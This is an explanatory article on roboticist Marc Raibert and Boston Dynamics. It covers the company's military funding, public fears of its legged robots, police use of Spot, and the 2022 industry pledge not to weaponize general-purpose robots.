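# Marc Raibert's public statements on robot fears, weaponization and artificial intelligence

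## Marc Raibert, Boston Dynamics and military funding

Marc Raibert (born 1949) is an American roboticist who founded Boston Dynamics, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, that makes legged robots. From 1980 until Google bought the company in 2013, the US military funded much of Raibert's work on legged robots, especially through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research with possible military uses. Online videos made the robots famous and frightened many viewers. Interviewers have since asked Raibert about that fear, about armed robots and about whether intelligent machines are a threat.

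### From a hopping machine to Boston Dynamics

Raibert studied electrical engineering at Northeastern University and then brain science at MIT, where he earned a doctorate in 1977. He says he turned to robotics in 1974, when he followed a professor back to the lab and saw a robot arm on a table in perhaps a thousand pieces. He told that story in a February 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Marc Raibert*.

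Walking robots at the time were slow. At a conference on animal movement, Raibert heard a talk about a six-legged robot that always kept at least three feet on the ground, so it was stable like a table. He thought this was the wrong way to represent how animals move, since they bounce, spend time in the air and have to predict where they will land. So he tried the opposite extreme, a one-legged machine that had to keep hopping to balance.

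The control problem had three parts. At the top of each hop, all the energy of the bounce is in the height, so the machine can measure how high it has gone and add or remove energy for the next hop. It then has to choose where to put its foot relative to its centre of mass. While the foot is on the ground, it has to apply a twisting force between leg and body to keep the body upright. A simplified version worked in about 1982 and a fully three-dimensional one in 1983.

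Raibert did this at the Leg Laboratory, which he started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, after three years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and moved to MIT in 1986. He founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 and left MIT in 1995. The company began with software for simulating bodies in motion, and only drifted back to robots when Sony hired it to make the Aibo robot dog run. These are its main machines since then:

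- BigDog (2005), a four-legged load carrier with a gasoline engine, which DARPA paid for.
- LittleDog, a small four-legged robot for DARPA, on which other laboratories tested their own control software.
- LS3, the Legged Squad Support System, a larger successor to BigDog.
- PETMAN, a two-legged mannequin for testing suits that protect against chemicals.
- Cheetah, a four-legged runner that reached 28 miles per hour.
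- Atlas, a humanoid robot, at first for a DARPA contest in disaster response and now for factory work.
- Spot, a battery-powered four-legged robot that customers use mostly for industrial inspection.
- Stretch, a wheeled robot that moves boxes in warehouses.

### The owners, and Raibert's place in the company

Boston Dynamics has had three owners since 2013. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in June 2017 to sell it to the Japanese technology group SoftBank (Fortune, 2017). In December 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell control to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai in a deal that valued Boston Dynamics at $1.1 billion (SoftBank Group, 2020). The companies announced the sale's completion in June 2021 (SoftBank Group, 2021). SoftBank kept a minority stake, but in July 2026 it used its option to sell Hyundai the last 9.65 percent, according to Nam (2026), which would leave no outside shareholder.

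Raibert was chief executive until 2019, when Robert Playter, a colleague since the Leg Laboratory, took over. Raibert stayed as chairman, and *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (Bartneck, 2022) gives him that title in May 2022. Later that year he founded a separate research institute. SoftBank bought it from Hyundai in November 2026, according to *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026).

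It is unclear whether Raibert still sits on the Boston Dynamics board. The last firm evidence is from February 2024, when he told Fridman, "I'm on the board but I'm not officially connected." Playter stepped down in February 2026, and Rohit Prasad, formerly of Amazon, became chief executive on October 7. Prasad should also get a board seat, subject to approval, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* (Pearl, 2026) covers the same appointment without mentioning Raibert. None of this shows that Raibert has left the board, but the institute he founded no longer belongs to the Hyundai group, which removes one obvious reason for him to be on it. Anyone who calls him chairman today is relying on old information.

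### Raibert's account of the money

Raibert's first funding came from an endowed chair, not the military. While he was at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the computer graphics pioneer Ivan Sutherland encouraged him to take on a project at Caltech. Raibert listed three projects, putting "Pogo stick robot" in the middle and making the other two sound as boring as he could. Sutherland picked the robot and gave him about $3,000 from the chair. The model Raibert built with the money did not work.

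Raibert and Sutherland took the skeleton of a one-legged robot to Washington in a small suitcase. Sutherland had once worked at DARPA, and Raibert says that in those days you could walk in and see who was there. They found Craig Fields, then a program manager and later the agency's director, who looked at the skeleton and wanted to fund the work. When Raibert arrived at Carnegie Mellon in 1980, Fields sent $250,000. Fridman asked whether Raibert had seen at the time where this might lead. "No," Raibert said. The idea that it would lead to practical machines "wasn't anywhere in my head"; he was an academic who wanted to make some progress and impress his colleagues.

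Boston Dynamics had no investors until Google, about twenty years after its founding, and Raibert tells a story that shows how this limited the company. In the late 1990s it built a simulator for training surgeons, who lined up at a trade show to compete for high scores and then expected the company to pay them for their advice. The firm had only 12 or 15 people and could not afford the marketing needed to sell to hospitals, so Raibert and a colleague dropped the product. A research agency that pays for development in advance is a much easier customer for such a firm. This probably explains much of why the company relied on DARPA, though Raibert does not draw that conclusion himself.

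BigDog came out of a DARPA program in what the agency called biodynamics. Raibert recalls that DARPA received 42 proposals and funded three, including BigDog and a climbing robot. In an earlier interview with The Engineer, a British magazine, he dated the BigDog contract to 2003 and called it the company's first contract for a robot. As a milestone, DARPA required the robot to travel the Guadalcanal Trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. BigDog balanced itself and placed its own feet, but it relied on a skilled operator walking nearby to see the terrain. The team spent a lot of time there, and Raibert told Fridman, "Those were fun days." Years later they returned with an electric forerunner of Spot, and a complete amateur could drive it up and down the trail on the first attempt.

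Raibert's frankest remark about military funding came in passing, late in the interview, when Fridman asked about competitors. He said Boston Dynamics had none to speak of for most of his time there, except perhaps when seeking DARPA funding, which it "got very good at getting". Even then, it often avoided competing by building the robots that other teams used, as in the LittleDog program and DARPA's robotics challenge.

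In the interview, which runs to an hour and three quarters, neither Fridman nor Raibert treats the military money as an ethical choice. Fridman never asks whether Raibert hesitated to take it, and Raibert never raises the matter. The people mentioned from the defence world (Fields, the program manager behind BigDog, a Marine who liked to ask "Why not?") appear as people who helped. The interview is a fond engineering history told to a friendly host, not a defence of military funding.

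### What the military wanted

DARPA wanted BigDog and LS3 to carry some of the heavy loads that soldiers on foot take over ground where vehicles cannot follow. Raibert told The Engineer that BigDog had carried 340 pounds, gone 13 miles and climbed difficult terrain, but never all in one outing. LS3 had to do all three at once, carrying up to 400 pounds over 20 miles of rough ground on missions of up to 24 hours. It also had to follow a leader without a dedicated driver, so that the leader could attend to other things. The LS3 award was $32 million for a 30-month project.

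In *Why the Marines Don’t Want Google’s Robot Soldiers in Combat*, Fortune reporter Barb Darrow wrote at the end of 2015 that the Marines had turned the robot down because it was too noisy (Darrow, 2015). A robot that carries 400 pounds needs a strong gasoline engine, and a spokesman for the Marines' Warfighting Lab called it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". Darrow also reported that Raibert, in an email to a Boston news site, acknowledged that BigDog had been noisy but said later versions were considerably quieter. That was true, but it did not fully answer the complaint, because the quieter robot, Spot, could not carry as much.

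None of the funded projects that Raibert or the press describe involved a weapon. The robots carried loads, climbed walls, ran fast, tested protective suits or served as research platforms. CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* (2014) adds a river surveillance robot called Robogator, which is about as close to an operational military role as any on the list except LS3. That article relies on procurement records for unclassified projects only, so it doesn't rule out others. Even an unarmed robot helps soldiers fight if it carries a squad's equipment into the field.

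The best figures for this funding come from the same article, which reports that Boston Dynamics received $27.8 million from DARPA, the Army and the Navy in 2011, $33.2 million in 2012 and $31.2 million in 2013, or about $92 million in three years. The $250,000 from 1980 that Raibert tells the story about is small by comparison.

### Google and the end of the contracts

In roughly its first eight months under Google, the company received a single payment of $1.1 million from DARPA for its part in the robotics challenge. CIO's reporter could not establish why the funding had largely stopped. PYMNTS's *Softbank Buys Robotics Company Boston Dynamics From Google* attributes this to the company no longer pursuing DARPA contracts under Google.

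That fits what the press reported about Google's intentions in December 2013, though Google was less open about them than later accounts suggest. TNW (2013) quotes the New York Times as writing that Google would honour the existing military contracts but "did not plan to move toward becoming a military contractor on its own". The Lincoln Daily News attributes the promise about existing contracts to an unnamed person familiar with the deal and adds that Google declined to comment. Google seems to have kept the promise, since Marines were still testing LS3 in Hawaii in July 2014.

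Raibert's public comment on Google's purchase was about ambition and resources. Engadget, quoting the Times, reported that he was excited by Google's ability "to think very, very big". He did not present the sale as a way out of defence work. He explained the change of direction to Fridman by describing how Spot began. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had asked for a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating in a house with people in it.

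### What Raibert has defended

Raibert gave his most direct answer about working for the military to The Engineer in about 2010, soon after the LS3 award. Asked about uses outside defence, he said the company was interested but had so much defence work that it was hiring as fast as it could. The interviewer then brought up armament and asked whether Raibert had ethical concerns about how others might deploy the robots.

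Raibert began by doubting that anyone should care, saying, "I'm an engineer who builds robots". He said some people hold designers responsible for every possible use of a system, while others think designers only build a platform and users are responsible for what they do with it. He leaned towards the second view, describing his robots as vehicles that could be loaded with sacks of rice or with bullets. But he added that he had been thinking about it and was not sure he had the answer yet.

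The comparison with a vehicle is reasonable for a machine on general sale, since the maker does not know what buyers will do with it. It is weaker for the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), because DARPA wrote the requirements around a squad of soldiers and Boston Dynamics knew who the user was before it designed the robot. Raibert's view still has some support, because the known use was carrying things. Building a mule for an army is different from building a weapon, and Boston Dynamics later publicly ruled out building weapons.

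George Lucas, who taught ethics at the Naval Postgraduate School, told CIO that working for the military is not necessarily evil, but "it always raises the question of what exactly DARPA wants you to do". He said part of the worry is that researchers do not control what happens to their work afterwards. In his platform view, Raibert accepts that loss of control and assigns the responsibility to someone else. By contrast, Schaft, a Tokyo company that Google bought in the same year as Boston Dynamics, decided in 2014 to stop taking military funding and pay for its own work.

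Raibert also insisted that his company did not exist to be a military contractor and that it was motivated by advancing robotics, though this defence survives only in a paraphrase by an NZ Herald journalist. The stated motive is believable, and his wish to build the hopping machine before he had met anyone from DARPA is good evidence for it. But it does not show much about what the company was in practice. When The Engineer interviewed him, the main alternative market he could name for such robots was entertainment, where Boston Dynamics had no business.

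According to Bartneck, Playter credits the early military funding with letting the company create its fundamental technology. This is a clearer argument than Raibert's that the money was worth taking because of what the company built with it. Raibert comes close when he tells Fridman that BigDog "put us on the map", but he is describing what happened to the company. He does not return to the question he left open with The Engineer.

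## Why robots frighten people, and Raibert's answer

People who say a robot frightens them can mean at least three things. They may feel uneasy because it moves as if it were alive. They may fear that it will act on its own, like the robots in films. Or they may fear what its owners, such as a police force or an army, will do with it. Engineers can reduce the unease by changing how the robot looks, sounds and moves, and can answer the fear of autonomy by explaining who or what controls it. They can do much less about the fear of owners, which is about people and power. Raibert has spoken about all of these worries, but he rarely separates them.

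### Raibert's remarks, from BigDog to Spot

Raibert also talked about frightened viewers in the interview, from about 2010, where he compared his robots to vehicles that could carry rice or bullets. The Engineer had introduced BigDog by mentioning the "uncanny valley", the discomfort many people feel at things that seem almost alive, such as waxworks. Raibert agreed that "people do find it creepy". He said that about a third of the 10,000 or so YouTube responses to the BigDog videos came from people who were scared and thought the robots were coming for them. But he said his team's strongest reaction was pride at having come so close to what makes people and animals animate.

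The figure of a third is Raibert's own estimate, and it covers only people who commented, some of whom were surely joking. It also combines unease at the robot's movement with fear of a robot that hunts people. Raibert responded with pride, which addresses only the movement. BigDog had bare metal joints, a whining engine and no head, so its looks can hardly explain why it seemed alive. Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he once thought a robot should look like a pile of junk when standing still and seem to have some kind of life only when it moved. He could not have removed the unease at its movement without giving up that goal.

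Boston Dynamics' videos probably made the fear of autonomy worse. Raibert said at a WIRED festival that the first one spread because someone took it from the company's website and posted it (Simon, 2018, *How Boston Dynamics' Robot Videos Became Internet Gold*). It had 3.5 million views within weeks. Raibert then did the final edit on most of the company's videos until about 2020, and his rule was to explain nothing and let people see the robot perform. The clips typically left out the engineer standing nearby with a remote control, according to the Associated Press article *Boston Dynamics' scary robot videos*. Viewers who saw no operator would tend to assume there wasn't one. Raibert told Fridman he now understands the criticism of the BigDog videos for this omission. His team wanted to show legs climbing a hill, while viewers were thinking about autonomy.

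At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2018, Raibert said on stage that many people on YouTube like the robots, and he wondered whether the others were really afraid or only "afraid on purpose", as at a horror film. Fear on purpose is plausible for someone watching at home, who can stop the video at any time, but not for someone who meets the robot in a stairwell with police behind it.

The other remark comes from a short Associated Press interview, *Maker of fearsome animal robots slowly emerges from stealth* (O'Brien, 2018). Asked about fears that the robots could one day kill people, Raibert said the company did think about that, but that cars, airplanes, computers and lasers all have more than one use too. If anything was scary, he said, "it's just that people are scary". He did not rule out future military applications. This is his most direct answer to the fear of the robots' owners,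 and it mostly concedes that the fear is reasonable. If people are the frightening part, it matters which people get the robots, and Raibert did not say who should.

His answers to the fear of autonomy came a little later and are more convincing. In its introduction to a podcast with Raibert, probably from autumn 2020, WIRED called the robots' agility unnerving and mentioned jokes about a robot apocalypse. Raibert talked about the robots' limits. He said they were good at moving and at perceiving the world around them, but "there's a lot more we need to do".

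He was more specific in March 2021, in CBS News' *Boston Dynamics*, a *60 Minutes* report. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked Playter, then chief executive, about the fear of robots. Playter called the rogue robot a powerful story but fiction, and said that robots "don't have agency". Responding to Cooper's remark that Atlas is not a thinking machine, Raibert distinguished cognitive intelligence (making plans and decisions) from athletic intelligence (managing the body's posture and energy). Atlas mostly had the athletic kind. It could walk in a circle if told to, but it could not go and find a soda.

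This is a good answer because anyone with access to the robot could check it. But it holds only while the robots lack cognitive intelligence, and the following year Raibert founded what is now the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute, partly to give robots that intelligence.

By the time he spoke to Fridman in February 2024, Raibert had moved from explaining the robots to doubting that people fear them much. He said the media and YouTube commenters like to call the robots terrifying, but when he takes Spot to his talks, a crowd gathers that wants to take selfies, drive it, pet it and put clothes on it. He added, "maybe it's self-selecting". It is, because people who dread robots would avoid Spot. YouTube commenters are self-selected too, so neither his crowds nor his figure of a third of commenters being frightened shows how common the fear is among the public.

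In a talk at Boston University that September, Raibert listed "Ethics and Society" as one of the Institute's four main lines of work, alongside athletic intelligence, cognitive intelligence and hardware design. Grzybowski's *Making the Future Happen with Marc Raibert* says this work would cover attitudes to robots and the ethics of designing them. Raibert had previously judged those attitudes from comments and crowds. The article opens with a comparison to the killer robots of *Terminator*, which is Grzybowski's rather than Raibert's.

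### Larry Page's request

Larry Page treated fear of robots as a design problem when he asked for one that would be less intimidating in a house than BigDog. Raibert told Fridman that Page made the request in a meeting. Raibert answered, "Yeah, we could do that," and the team started work.

BigDog and LS3 had hydraulic legs powered by a gasoline engine. The company had also built a hydraulic robot that ran on a battery. For Page's robot, it made a fully electric prototype the size of today's Spot, with no hydraulics. Raibert says a house is in some ways harder for a robot than the woods, where it can take any path up a hill and has nothing to damage. Indoors, it must not bang into walls or leave scuff marks.

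O'Brien reports that Google's public relations staff worried in leaked emails about "negative threads" on social media over Boston Dynamics' "terrifying" videos. A former Boston Dynamics engineer told O'Brien that people at the company knew the robots frightened viewers and that it regularly got hate mail, but that Raibert never felt a need to explain himself. Page's request suited Raibert better, because Page wanted a different machine rather than an explanation.

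A smaller, quieter robot is less alarming to stand next to, so the redesign was a sensible response to physical intimidation. It did not address the fear of robots' owners, and may have made that fear more pressing, because a robot small enough to fit in a family home can also be used to search one. When Boston Dynamics prepared to sell the machine as SpotMini in 2018, it intended the robot to be used as a security guard with cameras.

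### Does familiarity dispel the fear?

Fridman suggested that people will come to accept a robot with a camera in the home, as they have accepted phones with cameras and microphones, and Raibert agreed. If they are right, contact with robots should make people more comfortable with them, and the Institute set out to measure whether it does.

In the summer of 2025 the Institute opened a free "Robot Lab" in a shopping mall in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where visitors could drive a Spot. Raibert told MassLive that it was good for people "to see the bright side" (*The robots have taken over this store at a Cambridge mall*). *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Three of its five authors work at the Institute and the other two at MIT.

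Over ten weeks, 840 of 10,943 visitors drove the robot and agreed to take part, and 753 of them, aged eight and over, completed surveys before and after driving. The median drive lasted three and a half minutes. Staff decorated the driving area as a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster scene, and changed it every few weeks. In each survey, people rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel encountering a robot in each of five settings, and how well this robot would work there.

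| Setting | Comfort before | Change | Suitability before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
| Outdoor or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |

All the increases are statistically significant, but most are small. A rise of 0.21 is equivalent to about one person in five moving up one step while everyone else did not change. Women's comfort with a robot at home rose from 3.08 to 3.34, still below men's starting score of 3.48.

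In the disaster setting, people thought a robot would work very well but were not especially comfortable about meeting one. Driving Spot narrowed that gap more than any other. Park and colleagues suggest that media images of four-legged robots as military or police tools may explain some of the discomfort, but this is a guess because the survey did not ask about it.

After driving, 73.9 percent said they felt excited, 12.2 percent nervous and 4.8 percent scared. The low figures for nervousness and fear can't show that driving reduced fear, because the researchers asked about those feelings only afterwards. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone had volunteered to drive. Participants answered the second survey right after driving, with friendly staff nearby. The RAI Institute, in its own account of the project, calls lasting change "an open question".

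Still, a few minutes driving Spot made several hundred people somewhat more comfortable with robots, including in settings other than the one they drove in. This is decent evidence that driving a robot can ease discomfort with lifelike movement. Many drivers found the robot's doglike or dancelike tilting memorable, so they seem to have enjoyed the quality that some viewers find creepy. Driving may also calm the fear of autonomy, since people can see the robot obey them. It is less relevant to the fear of a robot's owners, because that fear is about someone else having the controls.

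Other research suggests that contact does not always help. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), researchers asked students about robots meant to help them with tasks such as studying, before and after they met one. Afterward, the students were more apprehensive (p = .012) and rated the robot as less useful to them (p = .034). These were social robots, not legged ones, so the result does not contradict the mall study. It does suggest that contact teaches people what a particular robot is like, which can make them like it less. Park and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on exposure as inconsistent and say that attitudes depend partly on who people imagine will deploy the robot.

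### The New York police and Spot

The New York Police Department acquired a Spot in December 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers used it in only a few cases, including an incident in the Bronx and one at a public housing building, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea*. After fierce criticism from the public, the City Council and civil liberties groups, the department ended the roughly $94,000 contract on April 22, 2021, four months early, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

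The critics complained mainly about the police. Connecticut Public (2021) connects the backlash to calls to cut the police budget and to concerns about militarization and abuses of force. CBS News' *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash* reports that a police official cited criticism over how the city polices low-income communities. But the robot's appearance mattered too. ABC7 New York's *NYPD's 'Digidog' returned, 'put down' after viral outrage* quotes a spokesperson for the mayor who called it "creepy, alienating."

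The police had a reasonable case. They said the robot kept officers out of harm's way, cost less than other robots they already used, and had become a target of "politics, bad information and cheap sound bites". In the Bronx, its camera let them confirm that the suspects in a home invasion had left, without putting an officer in the line of fire. But residents would not learn from any of this, or from taking selfies with Spot, when the police may send the robot in, what happens to the video, or whom to complain to.

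Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who works on robotics, argues that the unease is a reason for caution. He told WBUR in *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019) that Spot works much like older police robots but feels different, so police should publish a policy on its use. He said in Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025) that people's unease about robots "is not just a psychological quirk". He worries that if police overuse robots, the public will see the police as less human. On that view, getting people used to the machine could be harmful if it removes a useful warning.

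New York reversed its withdrawal in April 2023, when a new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the city had acquired two unarmed Spots for use in bomb threats and hostage situations. The change probably had more to do with politics than with growing fondness for the robot. Massachusetts State Police had been the first force in the country to use Spot, in 2019, and by November 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had it, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

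Raibert does not seem to have commented publicly on the New York case. The nearest thing to a reply is his 2018 remark that people are the scary part, and the New York critics could have agreed with that. On a POLITICO podcast, Playter did respond to the backlash over police use. According to Boston Dynamics' summary, he said that notions of robots taking over the world are fantasies fueled by fear. This addresses the fear of autonomy, but the New Yorkers who objected were mostly worried about the police.

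The company's better answer was in its leases. Michael Perry, then its vice president for business development, told WBUR in 2019 that they forbade using Spot to "physically harm or intimidate people". He said the company leased the robots instead of selling them partly so that it could take one back if a customer broke the terms. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts replied that terms of service were "just insufficient" and that the state needed a law. Perry's remedy also works only if Boston Dynamics still owns the robot, and The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025) reports that New York bought its two outright.

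## Weapons on general-purpose robots and the 2022 pledge

Boston Dynamics' leases forbade using Spot to harm people, but they bound only the company's own customers. On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies went further and promised in an open letter, "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized", not to put weapons on their robots. They gave the letter first to the news site Axios.

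Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* lists the other signers as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Agility makes Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot. ANYbotics, in Switzerland, and Unitree, in China, make four-legged robots that compete with Spot. Clearpath, in Canada, is best known for wheeled research robots. Open Robotics is best known for ROS, free software that many laboratories and companies use to build their robots. Boston Dynamics says it led the coalition. In Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics describes a year of discussion among colleagues at the six organisations and calls itself a co-author.

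### What the companies promised

Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* is narrower than its heading suggests. The signers object to adding weapons to robots that are widely available to the public, work autonomously or by remote control, and can get into places where people live and work. They say that arming such robots creates new risks of harm and serious ethical problems, and damages public trust in a technology from which they expect great benefits.

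Trust is also a business concern. Playter told Axios by email that for society to accept the technology, "the public needs to know they can trust it". The promise can still be sincere, and the commercial motive probably makes it more reliable, as long as the signers sell mainly to factories, warehouses and laboratories. A company whose best customer was an army would have less reason to keep the promise.

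Homemade videos of armed robots prompted the letter. One from July 2022 showed a four-legged Unitree robot firing a weapon, and the Russian hoverbike maker Alexander Atamanov had reportedly armed it, according to Military Times (2022). Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, confirms that robots from some of the signers appeared in such videos, so the companies were partly responding to what other people had done with the companies' products.

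The signers' central promise is that they "will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and will not support others in doing so. The words "general-purpose" seem to leave a signer free to design a separate machine as a weapon from the start. The promise about software removes much of that freedom, since such a machine would probably need the signer's software to walk.

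The remaining commitments are weaker. The signers promised to carefully review customers' intended uses of the robots "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. They created no body to monitor compliance and set no penalty for breaking the pledge.

The signers also write that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The letter therefore leaves aside armed drones and remotely operated guns, and falls short of a call for disarmament. But the pledge does not exempt governments, so a signer that mounted a rifle on its own robot for an army would still violate it.

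It is less clear what the signers think of armies arming robot dogs made by others, a practice that barely existed in 2022. They ask every developer and user to promise not to attach weapons to such robots, which seems to include military suppliers, but they don't ask governments to stop buying armed ones.

### Raibert's part

Raibert's name is not on the letter, which the companies signed as organizations, and Playter spoke for Boston Dynamics. Because Raibert was still on the company's board, he probably knew about the pledge and did not strongly object, but this is only an inference. He does not seem to have commented on the pledge in public, so its wording cannot be attributed to him.

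His closest known remark came three years earlier, in an interview with the news agency AFP at a technology conference in Lisbon. Bonnard (2019), in *Robots 'not evil' says Boston Dynamics as humanoids go viral*, reports him as claiming that Spot robots aren't evil and won't be turned into weapons. The words about weapons are the reporter's paraphrase, and could be either a promise about what Boston Dynamics would do, which Raibert had the power to keep, or a prediction about what buyers would do, which he couldn't guarantee. Courthouse News, which carried the same interview, quotes Raibert as saying that the company was so far working with people developing uses in construction, which may explain his confidence.

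In 2018 Raibert declined to rule out future military applications. That is compatible with what AFP reported, because an army can use a robot without arming it. The best place to look for his view after the letter is his long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast sixteen months later. He talks there about DARPA, Marines and competitors but doesn't mention the pledge or armed robots, and Fridman doesn't ask about either.

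The Institute is not one of the six signers, and it is unclear whether it has adopted a similar rule. Raibert told Fridman that the Institute had bought a good-sized fleet of Spots, so as a customer it may be bound by Boston Dynamics' terms, which forbid using the company's products as weapons. Raibert said the Institute was also starting to build its own robots, which those terms would not cover.

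### Four kinds of military involvement

Boston Dynamics treats four activities very differently: taking military research money, selling unarmed robots to armed forces, arming a robot, and letting a robot choose targets. People arguing about robots and armies often conflate them. The distinctions appear in the letter and in the company's own rules (a page of ethical principles and its terms of sale).

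| Activity | The 2022 letter | Boston Dynamics' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Taking military research money | No rule | No rule |
| Selling unarmed robots to armed forces | No rule against it | Allowed within the terms of use |
| Arming a robot | Signers promise not to do it or support it | Banned, with no exception for governments |
| Letting a robot choose targets | No separate rule | Banned, apparently even for an unarmed robot |

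Boston Dynamics is open about its military customers. In its principles, it describes serving governments that preserve safety and security as part of its mission, provided those governments follow its terms. In a blog post published with the letter, the company committed to partnering with police, fire brigades and the military, and listed jobs such as inspecting unexploded ordnance and investigating suspicious packages.

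Boston Dynamics is stricter than the letter on targeting. It refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems". Using an unarmed Spot to pick out people for a gunner elsewhere to shoot would break the company's rules but perhaps not the letter's, since nobody would have attached a weapon to the robot.

Some cases are unclear under either set of rules. Gizmodo Australia calls the company's principles "up for interpretation" and asks whether police would violate them by shooting an innocent man after Spot opened his front door. The terms of sale forbid using the robot to harm anyone or to enable weapons. A lawyer could argue either side, since the robot would have let the officers in but not shot anyone. Boston Dynamics would have to decide whether to act against a customer it values.

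### Can a company built on DARPA money oppose armed robots?

Five days after the letter, Fortune editor Oreskovic (2022) noted in *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* that Boston Dynamics began with military funding and designed products for the battlefield. He concluded only that nobody should be surprised when someone turns a robot into a weapon. But the same history supports a harsher charge, that a company built on DARPA money cannot consistently oppose armed robots.

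The charge mostly fails in that form, because the company's known military projects were unarmed and a firm can consistently sell an army trucks while declining to sell it tanks.

The charge also misstates Boston Dynamics' position. The company has said that it won't arm its own robots and that civilians shouldn't be able to arm any company's robots, but it has not said that armies should do without armed robots. *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (Playter, 2023), prepared for a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023, describes state bills that the company was helping to develop against making, selling or using a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The bills did not apply to military systems and contractors, and Playter called this appropriate.

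A better version of the charge starts from the signers' own argument that armed mobile robots are newly dangerous because they can reach places earlier machines could not. DARPA funded much of Boston Dynamics' work on that ability, beginning with BigDog. A company that refuses to arm its robots can still have done the hardest part of the work for someone else who arms them.

The best reply is that the same legs also carry Spot around factories and up to suspected bombs, and that a company that helped make a dangerous use possible has more reason than others to try to prevent it. This is fair, but it gives the designer more responsibility than Raibert's platform view did. A company that reviews its customers' plans and forbids some uses by contract has given up part of that view.

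Raibert's example of a vehicle loaded with rice or bullets shows the change. Boston Dynamics now forbids customers to use its robots "to enable weapons", which on a strict reading rules out carrying the bullets. It might even rule out LS3, since a squad's equipment includes ammunition.

Boston Dynamics' position has changed, and acknowledging this would be its simplest defence against the charge of inconsistency. Instead, the company describes itself as having long opposed weaponization. Playter told the Senate forum that the rule had been in the terms of sale since the company started selling its robots. That may well be true, but DARPA had been paying for the robots long before those sales began.

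### How the pledge has held up

Critics doubted the pledge from the start. Military Times called "when possible" the key phrase in the promise to review customers' plans, and questioned whether anyone would follow it to the letter. It also pointed to Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign. At a US Army trade conference in 2021, Ghost had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle with a thermal camera and a claimed effective range of 1,200 metres, so an army that wanted an armed robot dog could still turn to Ghost.

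The signers had partly conceded the point in advance, writing that their commitment alone was not enough and asking policymakers to prohibit misuse. Open Robotics was the most candid about its limits. It explained that its licences are so permissive that it would find it difficult, "if not impossible", to stop people from building weapons with its software. It could promise only not to provide them with expertise or labour. When a maker of free software signs the pledge, it therefore restricts its own staff but does little to limit its users.

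Fourteen months later, Playter reported only modest technical progress. Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone had weaponized it, and had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking". He suggested that the government fund the research or offer a prize for it. He also discussed an emergency stop that would let people disable a misused robot. However, a robot that loses power on a staircase may fall on someone, and if any bystander can stop a robot, so can an armed suspect whom the police sent it to watch.

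By then, the company had tightened one rule, requiring police customers in the United States to write and publicly share a policy on their use of the robot. This addresses part of the unease about police robots. Playter's statement includes no example of Boston Dynamics refusing a sale or cutting off a customer over weapons, so it doesn't show how strictly the company enforces its terms.

Playter also mentioned a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog armed with an M72 rocket launcher, without naming the manufacturer. He raised it while discussing foreign competition and the security risks of foreign robots, not in his recommendations on weapons. The bills he supported would not have stopped the test, because they did not restrict the military. Press reports have also identified Unitree robots among the armed robot dogs in Chinese military exercises. If those reports are right,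 Unitree may still have kept its promise, since an army can buy a robot on the open market and add the gun itself, but the promise does little to prevent this once a cheap robot is on general sale.

None of these cases shows a signer arming a robot or helping someone else do it. The pledge has some value, because an army that wants a manufacturer's help with an armed robot has to look beyond the six companies that signed. But it is a weak way to keep weapons off general-purpose robots, because the companies can't control resale and the laws they asked for would not apply to the best-funded buyers.

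Signers' robots have been moving into military work that the pledge allows. South (2026) reports in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* that Agility and the robotics firm Asylon announced a contract on December 3, 2026, to bring Digit to an aircraft maintenance depot at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. Digit will join drones and four-legged robots that already inspect aircraft there. Asylon told South that a full manual inspection of a C-5 transport plane takes four to six weeks, and that robots and software could cut this to days or hours.

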